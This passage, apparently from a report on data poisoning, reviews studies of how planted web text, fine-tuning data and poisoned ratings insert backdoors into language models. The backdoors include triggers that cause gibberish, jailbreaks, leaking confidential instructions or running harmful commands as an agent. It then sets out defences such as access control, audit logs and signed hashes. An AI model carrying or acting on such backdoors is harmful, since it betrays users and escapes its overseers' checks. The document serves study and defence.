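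The 0.13 percent of Common Crawl that Graf and colleagues cite is a success rate, so an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to fill that share of it. They point out that this would be more data than all of Wikipedia, which makes the route look bigger than it is.

### What happens to the comments after that

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested such rewriting on four kinds of planted text. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents, compared with 6.7 percent for the trigger for a backdoor and 1.2 percent for strings of random characters. Rewriting would therefore remove most backdoors planted this way but leave most false opinions in place.

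They then trained five small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text that contained planted claims, such as that Citroën cars are better than Renaults. They measured how often a model gave a sentence favouring Citroën a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. An unpoisoned model with 1.3 billion weights gave the attacker's version the higher probability 52.5 percent of the time. When planted text made up 0.1 percent of the training data, the figure was 71.5 percent.

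Those results came before fine-tuning, the later round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on ordinary conversations and safety examples with no planted text, most of the effect disappeared. The shift fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model, from 20.7 to 0.9 in the second largest, and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The remaining shifts in the two largest models could be due to chance, since there were only 20 test pairs for each rivalry. Planted text without question-and-answer labels, the hardest kind to filter out, had no remaining effect in the largest model after fine-tuning.

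This is good news for developers if the trend holds for models hundreds of times larger, which nobody has shown. It also may not apply to backdoors. Graf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which backdoors planted at this stage persisted through fine-tuning and safety training.

The amounts in the two halves of the study also don't match. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), so even the lowest dose tested, 0.001 percent, is about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of average length. That is 40 times the 250 comments in the earlier calculation, and planting them would take close to eight million attempts. So the study shows that comments can get into training data and that enough planted text can shift a raw model, but not that an attacker could realistically post enough comments to shift a finished assistant.

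Advertisers can also put text on other people's pages, but crawlers didn't pick it up. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. A visitor's browser runs code to fetch the advertisement after the page loads, and Common Crawl saves the page without running that code. Crawlers that did run the code missed advertisers' text too, because most advertisements sit in separate frames that the crawlers couldn't read.

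The researchers suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately from the article, and treat pages with open comment forms as riskier. Site owners could require accounts or limit how fast people post. These measures matter most for languages with little text online, where an attacker needs fewer comments to make up a noticeable share of the text.

### Campaigns outside the laboratory

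People are already trying to influence or spoil models through the public web. Reports on these campaigns often combine three separate claims: that somebody put the material where crawlers would find it, that a developer trained a model on it, and that the training changed the model's answers. The first is fairly easy to prove, but the other two are hard to check because most developers don't publish their training data.

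Chatbots that search the web may repeat a planted claim they have just read, even if it was not in their training data. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put it on his own website. Leading chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later. Despite the post's title, they almost certainly found the ranking through search, because developers don't train and release new models overnight. Search also almost certainly explains the best-known success of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that tries to feed false stories to AI systems. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), that success was a false report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which appeared in an AI summary of search results.

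**The Pravda network.** This collection of websites, which republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk, is the largest known campaign. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for the network described only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

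There is strong evidence that the network's articles have entered public data. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, found 37 of the network's English articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 would make up only 0.002 percent of a two-billion-page release, but on a narrow subject, such as a rumour about one Ukrainian laboratory, the network could supply most of what a model reads.

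Nobody has shown that a developer trained on these pages. DFRLab tested for this by giving a raw model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it completed the rest from memory. The only suitable model available was Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The model completed an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. It could not do the same for Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. DFRLab concluded, correctly, that being in the archive doesn't guarantee being in the training data. But the failed test doesn't show that the Doppelgänger pages were left out, because a model can learn from a page without memorising it.

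*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's, from its training data.

Most of the debate has been about how much this manipulation affects chatbots. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.5 percent of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2 percent and were inconclusive in 18.2 percent.

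Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked four chatbots 13 questions in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported the false claim and 8 percent cited one of the network's sites. Nearly all of those citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. They concluded that the cause was a "data void", a topic on which a search finds few reliable sources, and that manipulation played little part.

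The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between 33 and 5 percent. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for asking obscure questions, and their own set included some broad, widely debunked claims. They are less convincing when they treat gaps in coverage and manipulation as alternatives. A network that publishes millions of articles will cover some topics that nobody else does, and exploiting such a gap is a form of manipulation even if it takes no special skill.

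Both studies mainly provide evidence about search, because a chatbot that cites a page has usually just retrieved it. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the target as the chatbots' "retrieved data". The newest and largest measurement also points to search. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6 percent of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 4.0 percent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of those citations, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. The overall rate of such citations did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute it mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

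If search is the main route, a developer can block the network's sites from search results without retraining a model. But in *SWARM* (2026), a study of 2,183 search results in nine languages, a blocklist of known outlets missed most of the pages that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because many were on mainstream sites.

Poison Fountain, a campaign openly hostile to AI, began in January 2026. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of program code with deliberate errors (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, drawing on a report in The Register). An anonymous source told The Register that the people behind the campaign work for major US AI companies.

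The project states on its website that it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore gives no count of participating websites and says it remains to be seen whether AI companies can easily filter the material out. Links that all lead to the same few sources should be easy to block once a developer knows about them. Code with subtle errors would be harder to recognise if website owners copied it onto their own pages, because a filter that looks for natural, well-formed text doesn't check whether a program works.

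Lakera, a company that sells AI security products, reports that in January 2025 researchers documented hidden instructions in code comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It says that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on this code and that the model picked up a backdoor. If true, this case would matter most, because it would confirm all three steps: someone planted text, a developer collected it by accident, and the model changed as a result.

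Lakera's account doesn't establish that much. Planting text on GitHub is easy, and there is little reason to doubt that it happened. But Lakera is reporting other people's findings and has products to sell, and it describes the model sometimes as a fine-tuned model and sometimes as R1 itself, which would be different incidents. If the researchers tested R1 through a service that could search the web, the model may have read the planted text while answering. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so anyone can run the model offline and try the supposed trigger. Without a result from that kind of test, the DeepSeek story is unconfirmed.

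## How much manipulated data does it take to change a model?

The estimate for planted web comments relied on a finding that 250 documents can be enough to insert a backdoor into a language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported this finding, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions. Earlier studies mostly measured poison as a share of the training data. For example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested simulated attacks that poisoned up to 0.1 percent of the data, or a billion tokens in every trillion.

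If the poisoned share of the training data determined whether an attack worked, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per weight, which comes to 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. Poisoning 0.1 percent of those tokens would take about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Few outsiders could get that much text past a developer's filters.

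### Testing the number against the share

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, following the 20-token rule. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data for each of the eight set-ups. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, producing 72 models in total.

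The simple backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while attacks with 100 documents never succeeded.

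The 250 manipulated documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. In the 600-million-weight model trained on 20 tokens per weight, they made up 0.0035 percent, more than 20 times as large a share, but the effect was about the same.

A second experiment varied the share of poisoned data more directly. The researchers continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from the halfway point of its original training on mixtures that contained between 0.1 and 5 percent poison. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far, almost regardless of how much clean text lay between them. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into the same batch, the group of examples that the algorithm processes in one step, perhaps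 because it has to receive a certain number of separate corrections.

### Why clean data may not dilute the poison

The roads authority's logistic regression shows how the number can matter more than the share. Suppose one column of the data is 1 if the remarks contain a certain odd phrase and 0 if they don't. For each record, the algorithm shifts that column's weight by an amount proportional to

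(p − y)·x,

where p is the predicted probability of a defect, y is 1 if the inspector found a defect and 0 if not, and x is the value in the column. Every record without the phrase has x = 0, so it leaves the weight where it was. The authority could add 20 million such records without directly weakening what the model has learned about the phrase.

A language model doesn't store what it learns about each phrase separately. The same weights serve many purposes, so training on clean text can disturb what the model learned from poisoned text. But ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it rarely contradicts the poison. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the extra clean text they are trained on. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

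The 250 figure is not a threshold for other kinds of model. If all the records with the odd phrase happened to describe sound repairs, a handful of such records might be enough to mislead a logistic regression that has no penalty on large weights.

### Fine-tuning, where contractors' data usually goes

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than the web text that models train on first, and people often write them to order. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather this data from outside contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied how feasible this is less than they have studied the poisoning of web data. Their own experiments don't test it, because they start with the poisoned data already in the set.

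The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They paired each poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. The rest of the set was harmless instructions. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The formula they fitted to the results implies that an 80 percent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They caution that other formulas would fit about as well.

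The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, this time with the switch to German. The success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed also depends on the learning rate, which determines how far each example moves the weights. In the smallest set, that number rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate.

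One labeller could presumably write 90 examples in a few days, so having thousands of honest workers does little to protect a programme. But the number of examples needed also varies with the behaviour the attacker wants. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate backdoor in 161 fine-tuning runs. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share of the data did not, but no attack worked with fewer than 750.

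### When clean data makes the poison stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported cases in which adding clean data strengthened the effect of a fixed amount of poisoned data. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from text that a copy of itself wrote.

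A model fine-tuned on only these poisoned lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A model fine-tuned on the combined data answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt contained the name Michael, and never on the control prompts. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 percent German answers.

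They also tested a small image classifier, which is closer in size to the roads authority's model. They fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8 percent of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5 percent. Adding 9,000 pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2 percent.

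The classifier, though, labeled almost every patched digit from 0 to 4 as a 7 with or without the extra clean pictures. It had therefore learned part of the backdoor from the poison alone, and here the clean pictures only spread the backdoor to new digits.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poison, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the behaviour, and it tends to attribute the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name settle the question. The strength of the backdoor, between 0 and 1, is

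L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c stand for the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger.

With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 0.76. With only 500 poisoned lists, the strength can't exceed 0.25, however much clean data the developer adds. The formula therefore still requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found. It doesn't explain why very large amounts of poisoned data worked without any clean data in one of the two language models.

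The kind of clean data matters a great deal. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poison that can survive filtering, found that a defender with enough trusted clean data can weaken an attack. The two results are compatible because the clean data in the two studies related to the poison differently.

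Training a trial model on one supplier's batch is a weak test for data buyers, because the batch may look harmless until they mix it with similar data from other suppliers.

### Poisoned human ratings

Ratings seem to be harder to poison than written examples. Developers often use ratings in two stages. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

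In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest rater who adds a trigger word to harmful requests and then prefers the more harmful answer. They used a public set of about 42,500 comparisons and models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

Corrupting the reward model took much less poisoned data than corrupting the chatbot. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the comparisons, 212 in all, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73 to 42.5 percent, which is worse than guessing, but did not lower its accuracy on ordinary prompts. The backdoor reached the chatbot only when about 5 percent of the comparisons, or some 2,100, were poisoned.

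A rater influences the chatbot only indirectly, because in the second stage the chatbot writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that this kind of training tolerates false ratings because honest raters often disagree. They assumed that the developer reuses the raters' prompts in the second stage and doesn't check the ratings for quality.

They suggest that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number here. Two passes through a set with 3 percent poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5 percent, even though the two passes showed the model more poisoned prompts in total. This evidence is weak, because seeing the same prompt twice is not the same as seeing two different prompts. They also kept the size of the set fixed, so the share and the number rose together. Hillel and colleagues' results on thumbs-up ratings suggest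 otherwise, since their fake financial news lost little of its effect when the share of false ratings fell to about a tenth of its original level.

Rando and Tramèr say 5 percent may be impractical for a real attacker. That seems right for a single rater, but less so for a coordinated group at a supplier that doesn't check its workers' identities.

### How much survives later training

A backdoor planted in web text must also survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Zhang and colleagues trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then gave them ordinary fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety. Three of the four attacks they tried still had measurable effects afterwards. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, another made it reveal its confidential instructions, and the third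 made it produce false claims.

The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the model obey harmful requests, did not survive, possibly because safety training directly opposes that behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their models were not capable enough to learn it.

The lowest share at which the gibberish attack clearly persisted was 0.001 percent, or a million tokens. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, and the 100 that failed came to about 168,000. So the two experiments roughly agree on the amount, although one result is given as a share and the other as a number of documents.

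The false beliefs need no trigger, so they could affect every user who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as which of two rivers is longer, and wrote poison that always favoured one answer in each pair. The poisoned models gave that answer the higher probability more often than clean models did. But Zhang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of poison for at most 100 claims, an average of at least a million tokens per claim. They also wrote the poison as conversations, whereas the planted comments that Graf and colleagues tested mostly lost their effect in fine-tuning.

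Souly and colleagues had mixed results on whether backdoors persist. The switch to German faded slowly as Pythia continued to train on clean text. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came before the clean ones, the backdoor almost vanished after 100,000 clean examples. Examples that opposed the behaviour weakened it much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown a backdoor surviving realistic safety training.

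Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor with a more dangerous behaviour, running a harmful command, can survive later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt produced the harmful command.

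With 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, the stronger of two triggers succeeded on 13.1 percent of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. The weaker trigger succeeded on only 10.5 percent in the largest model. The backdoor showed up clearly only after the first stage of clean training, which taught the model the format of its conversations. The two later stages barely changed the stronger trigger's success rate in the largest model.

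Hu and colleagues also tested the weaker trigger with smaller doses of poison. At 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents, the attack succeeded on 1.4 percent of prompts with the trigger and none without it. This small effect took ten times as many documents as were needed to reliably produce gibberish. The exact figures are unreliable, because they trained only one model at each dose and a dose 20 times higher did slightly worse. But 250 documents are probably not enough to produce every behaviour an attacker might want.

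The effect of model size is less settled. According to Banerjee and Aarne, Bowen and colleagues compared 24 models and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from a little poisoned data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. But Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and Zhang and colleagues found a clear trend for only one of their attacks. None of these experiments suggests that a larger model is safer. The largest model trained from scratch in them had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models have.

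### General damage depends on the share

An attacker who wants to make a model worse for everybody faces different arithmetic, because the clean data then does contradict the poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the tokens in language models' training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed

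Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results.

For models with a smooth loss, such as logistic regression, Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent a should generally be 2 when the poisoned share ε is small. Training on clean data brings the weights to the point where the loss is lowest. Poison moves them away from that point by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near that point rises with the square of the distance, so halving the poisoned share cuts the damage to about a quarter. In their language models, a was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. They attribute this to rare, extreme examples in the data.

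A contractor with 2 percent of the records would therefore struggle to make the roads authority's model noticeably worse overall, but it could do much more harm to one part of the model.

### One contractor, one type of repair

Suppose one of the 50 firms specialises in bridge joints, and all 400 of its records describe joint repairs. The other firms submit 100 joint repairs between them. Thirty percent of joint repairs are defective, whoever does them, so honest labels would mark 150 of the 500 as defective. The authority inspects any repair with a predicted defect probability of at least 20 percent.

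The firm now bribes an inspector to record all 120 of its defective repairs as "sound". Only 30 of the 500 joint repairs still count as defective, or 6 percent. If the data has a column for joint repairs and the model has no penalty on large weights, logistic regression will reproduce this figure exactly. Training moves the column's weight until p − y adds up to zero over all joint repairs, which makes the average prediction equal the recorded rate. If nothing else in the records distinguishes good joints from bad ones, the authority will stop inspecting joint repairs by every firm.

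The bribe would achieve almost nothing for a common type of repair:

| | Bridge joints | Potholes |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the training set | 500 | 10,000 |
| Truly defective | 150 (30%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Recorded defect rate after 120 changed labels | 6% | 28.8% |
| Changed labels needed to fall below 20% | 51 | 1,001 |

For joints, 51 false labels are enough, about 0.26 percent of all records. For potholes the firm would need 1,001, but it supplied only 400 records in total. A rule capping each contractor at, say, 5 percent of the data would not help, because this firm supplies 2 percent of all records but 80 percent of those for joints.

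More clean data helps only if it covers the same type of repair as the false records. Another 20,000 clean pothole records would leave the estimate for joints at 6 percent. But 900 more clean records of joint repairs, 30 percent of them defective, would raise it to 300 out of 1,400, or 21 percent, and the inspections would resume. The old assumption still holds within a single type of repair, because the clean records contradict the false ones.

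A record's position matters in another way when a model fits a line through numbers, for instance to predict how long a repair will last from the thickness of its asphalt. In ordinary least-squares regression, a record's pull on the line at its own thickness is

1/n + (x − m)²/S,

where n is the number of records, x is the record's thickness, m is the average thickness and S is the sum of (x − m)² over all the records. Suppose the 20,000 records average 5 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A record at 5 centimetres then has a pull of 1/20,000, and a record at 8 centimetres has ten times as much. A dishonest firm could therefore get more influence from a few unusual records than from many typical ones.

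The fraud involving joints would barely change the model's overall accuracy score, because the 120 false labels are 0.6 percent of the data. If the authority tests the model on records from the same source, the false labels will also match the model's predictions. To detect the fraud, the authority would have to check each type of repair separately against findings from an inspector whom the firm hasn't bribed. Once joint inspections stop, it will have no new findings to check against.

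## How can unauthorised changes to stored or transferred data be prevented and detected?

An attacker can get 51 false labels into the bridge-joint records without bribing an inspector, either by breaking into the authority's database and changing the labels directly or by using an inspector's stolen login to enter them one by one. Ordinary computer security can protect well against both methods, but only if it covers the records at every stage from the firm's office to the training run.

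### From the firm's office to the database

Each clerk needs a personal account, so the log shows who sent a record and the firm can block one person without blocking the others. A password alone is weak, because a clerk may type it into a fake copy of the portal. A security key, a small device that the clerk plugs in or taps, works only with the portal's real web address, so the fake site gets nothing it can reuse. The key doesn't help if malicious software on the office computer takes over the session after the clerk has logged in.

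The harm a thief can do therefore depends on what the stolen account is allowed to do. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software-security non-profit, recommends giving people only the access their work requires. A paving firm's account needs permission to add records for that firm, but not to edit old records or open anyone else's. The portal could also accept a record only if the authority had ordered that repair from that firm. A thief then couldn't invent repairs. If he filed a false record for a real repair, the portal would reject the crew's genuine record as a duplicate, and someone would probably report the problem.

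Programs have logins too, and it is easy to give them more access than they need. If the portal's database login allows editing, anyone who takes over the portal can rewrite all 20,000 records. If it allows only adding, the intruder can add false records but can't change the existing ones.

Access should also expire automatically. When the authority opens an account, it can set the account to expire on the contract's end date, and extend it if the contract is extended. Programs' credentials can expire in the same way. The attackers of both Trivy and LiteLLM used credentials that the owners had failed to cancel.

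Encryption protects the record on its way to the portal. The clerk's computer and the portal agree on a secret key when they connect, and use it to scramble the data and attach a check code to each piece. Someone who alters a piece on the way can't produce the right code without the key, so the portal rejects the altered piece. This protection ends where the portal decrypts the record, which may be on a hosting company's machine.

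The portal should hold each new record back before adding it to the training data. It can keep the record for a week in an area that training jobs can't read, and send the firm a list of everything that arrived under its name. The list has to go to an address that nobody can change from inside the account, or the thief will change it. A week's delay matters little if the authority retrains once a year, but the authority still has to decide whether to score the repair during that week.

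The NSA's advice not to store suspicious data at all seems wrong for a contractor portal, because 30 implausible records can also help show whether the firm or a thief sent them. A holding area keeps the records out of training without destroying them.

### Old versions, logs and a second pair of eyes

Versioned storage saves each correction as a new entry and keeps the old one, which an ordinary database would overwrite. If an intruder changes "defective" to "sound", the authority can still see both values. The NSA recommends versioned storage for every lasting change to training data, with a note of what changed. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest disks that allow each piece of data to be written only once, and extra copies in distant places.

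A log records who added, changed or approved what, and when. It should accept new entries but no edits, and sit on a system that the database's administrators don't control. Otherwise an intruder with an administrator's login can delete the record of their changes. OWASP suggests watching for changes at odd times, such as outside office hours. That would catch a careless intruder but miss a patient one who makes changes during office hours.

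Whoever adds data shouldn't also approve the training run. At the roads authority, one engineer could prepare the training set and a second official could approve it after reading a summary of what had changed since the last run, broken down by type of repair. The 120 changed labels in the bridge-joint example would go unnoticed in an overall total, but a line reading "bridge joints: 120 findings changed from defective to sound" would be hard to miss. The approval also has to cover the cleaning script, since one altered line there can change every record.

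Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of these controls impose "significant productivity taxes" and that the friction keeps companies from adopting them. An authority with a single engineer would have to find its second approver in another department, which is workable because the approver can read the summary without knowing machine learning.

### Hashes and signatures, step by step

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces a number that programs usually display as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single value in the file, such as a thickness from 5 to 6 centimetres, gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible numbers, so nobody can find a second file with the same hash by trying one file after another.

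Calculating a hash requires no secret, so someone who alters a file can also hash the altered version. A digital signature adds a secret by using two linked keys, a private key that only the signer holds and a public key that anyone may have.

RSA, an older signature method, illustrates the idea with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and a file's hash is 4.

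1. The signer raises the hash to the power of the private key and divides by 33. Since 4⁷ is 16,384, the remainder is 16, and that is the signature.
2. The checker raises the signature to the power of 3 and divides by 33. Since 16³ is 4,096, the remainder is 4.
3. The checker hashes the file again. If the result is 4, the signature is valid. If somebody has changed the file and its hash is now 5, the two numbers differ and the check fails.

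An attacker needs the private key to forge a signature for the altered file. The key in this example is easy to work out because 33 is 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, which no known method can factor in a reasonable time on today's computers. The NSA recommends newer signature methods that should also withstand quantum computers.

Hashes can protect the log too. The log stores with each entry the value

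hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the entry before it, and H is the hash function. Editing an old entry changes its hash and therefore every hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the authority should send the newest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor, every evening. The intruder's version would then not match the auditor's copy.

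### The check before training

The roads authority could have its portal hash each upload on arrival and send the hash to a list on a separate system. Before a training run, the official who approves the run would sign the list with a private key that the database's administrators can't use. The training job would check the signature, hash every file again, compare the results with the list, and stop before training if anything differs. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, describes the same procedure for model files and notes that it also works for datasets.

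The comparison has to run in both directions, because a job that checks only the files it finds won't notice that some are missing. Removing records can also poison data. If an intruder deleted 63 of the 150 defective joint repairs, the recorded defect rate would fall from 30 to 19.9 percent, just below the authority's threshold, and the authority would stop inspecting joints.

Keeping the list of hashes in the same folder as the files is convenient but gives almost no protection against an intruder, because anyone with permission to change a repair record can also change the list. They can alter the record, hash it, and replace the old hash with the new one, and the training job's check will pass. The list still catches accidental changes, such as those caused by a disk error or an interrupted copy.

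| Where the authority keeps the hashes | What an intruder who can change the files must also do |
|---|---|
| Beside the files, unsigned | Hash the altered files and overwrite the list |
| On a separate system, unsigned | Break into that system as well |
| Anywhere, signed | Steal the private key, or get the official to sign the altered list |

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, draws the same conclusion for finished models: a signature still protects a file when the attacker controls the storage and everything beside it. The signed list could therefore, in principle, be stored with the data, but it is better to keep it elsewhere, because an intruder could delete it or replace both the files and the list with last year's versions, whose signature is still valid. A version number in the list prevents this replacement if the job compares it with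 the version that the official approved.

An intruder can also change files after the job has checked them. If the job checks them at noon and reads them again at one o'clock, the intruder has an hour to do so. Hashing the files while the job copies them to its own disk closes most of that gap and adds little time. Kliukovkin found that hashing model files during download added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53 percent.

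When all the hashes match, the authority knows that the files have not changed since the portal hashed them, but not whether their contents are true. Hashes therefore help against the intruder in the database, but the authority has to rely on the login rules and the holding area against the thief.

Malicious code in the portal could also alter a record before the portal hashes it. CoSAI advises signing as early as possible for reasons like this. The firm could sign each record on the clerk's own computer, the earliest possible point, before sending it. A compromised portal then couldn't change a record unnoticed, and a thief with only the password couldn't submit one. But 50 paving firms would have to look after private keys, and some would lose them.

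Signing keys also leak, and anyone who has a key can sign anything with it. CoSAI describes a newer approach, used by the signing system Sigstore, in which the certificate behind a signature expires soon after the signer receives it, so a stolen certificate is of little use later. Sigstore also records signatures in a log that anyone can check. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating datasets and models, builds on Sigstore. None of these measures helps when the attacker controls the system that does the signing, as in the second attack on LiteLLM, where LiteLLM's own release system signed the malicious version.

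### Files that change for harmless reasons

A hash can't distinguish an attack from a harmless edit, and harmless edits are common on the web. The team that bought expired domain names also compared an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of captioned images, with what was at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, and websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures. A developer who required matching hashes would have discarded 62 percent of the images still available, presumably almost all of them harmless.

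Perceptual hashes tolerate harmless edits because they give similar pictures similar values. But an attacker can craft a picture that poisons the model and whose hash is still close enough to the original's to be accepted. The NSA suggests that dataset compilers periodically download the pictures again and review those that have changed, which is practical for a few thousand pictures but hardly for 1.8 million.

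Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two of the ten image datasets in that study already came with hashes. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each of these two and found only one that checked the hashes. They have since added an optional check to the tool that made 75 percent of the requests to their domains.

The roads authority mostly avoids this problem because it stores the files themselves, not a list of addresses. It still has a smaller version of the problem when its cleaning script converts inches to centimetres, because this legitimate change alters the hash of every affected record. The authority can hash the cleaned files as a new version and have the person who ran the script sign them, as the NSA advises for any revision.

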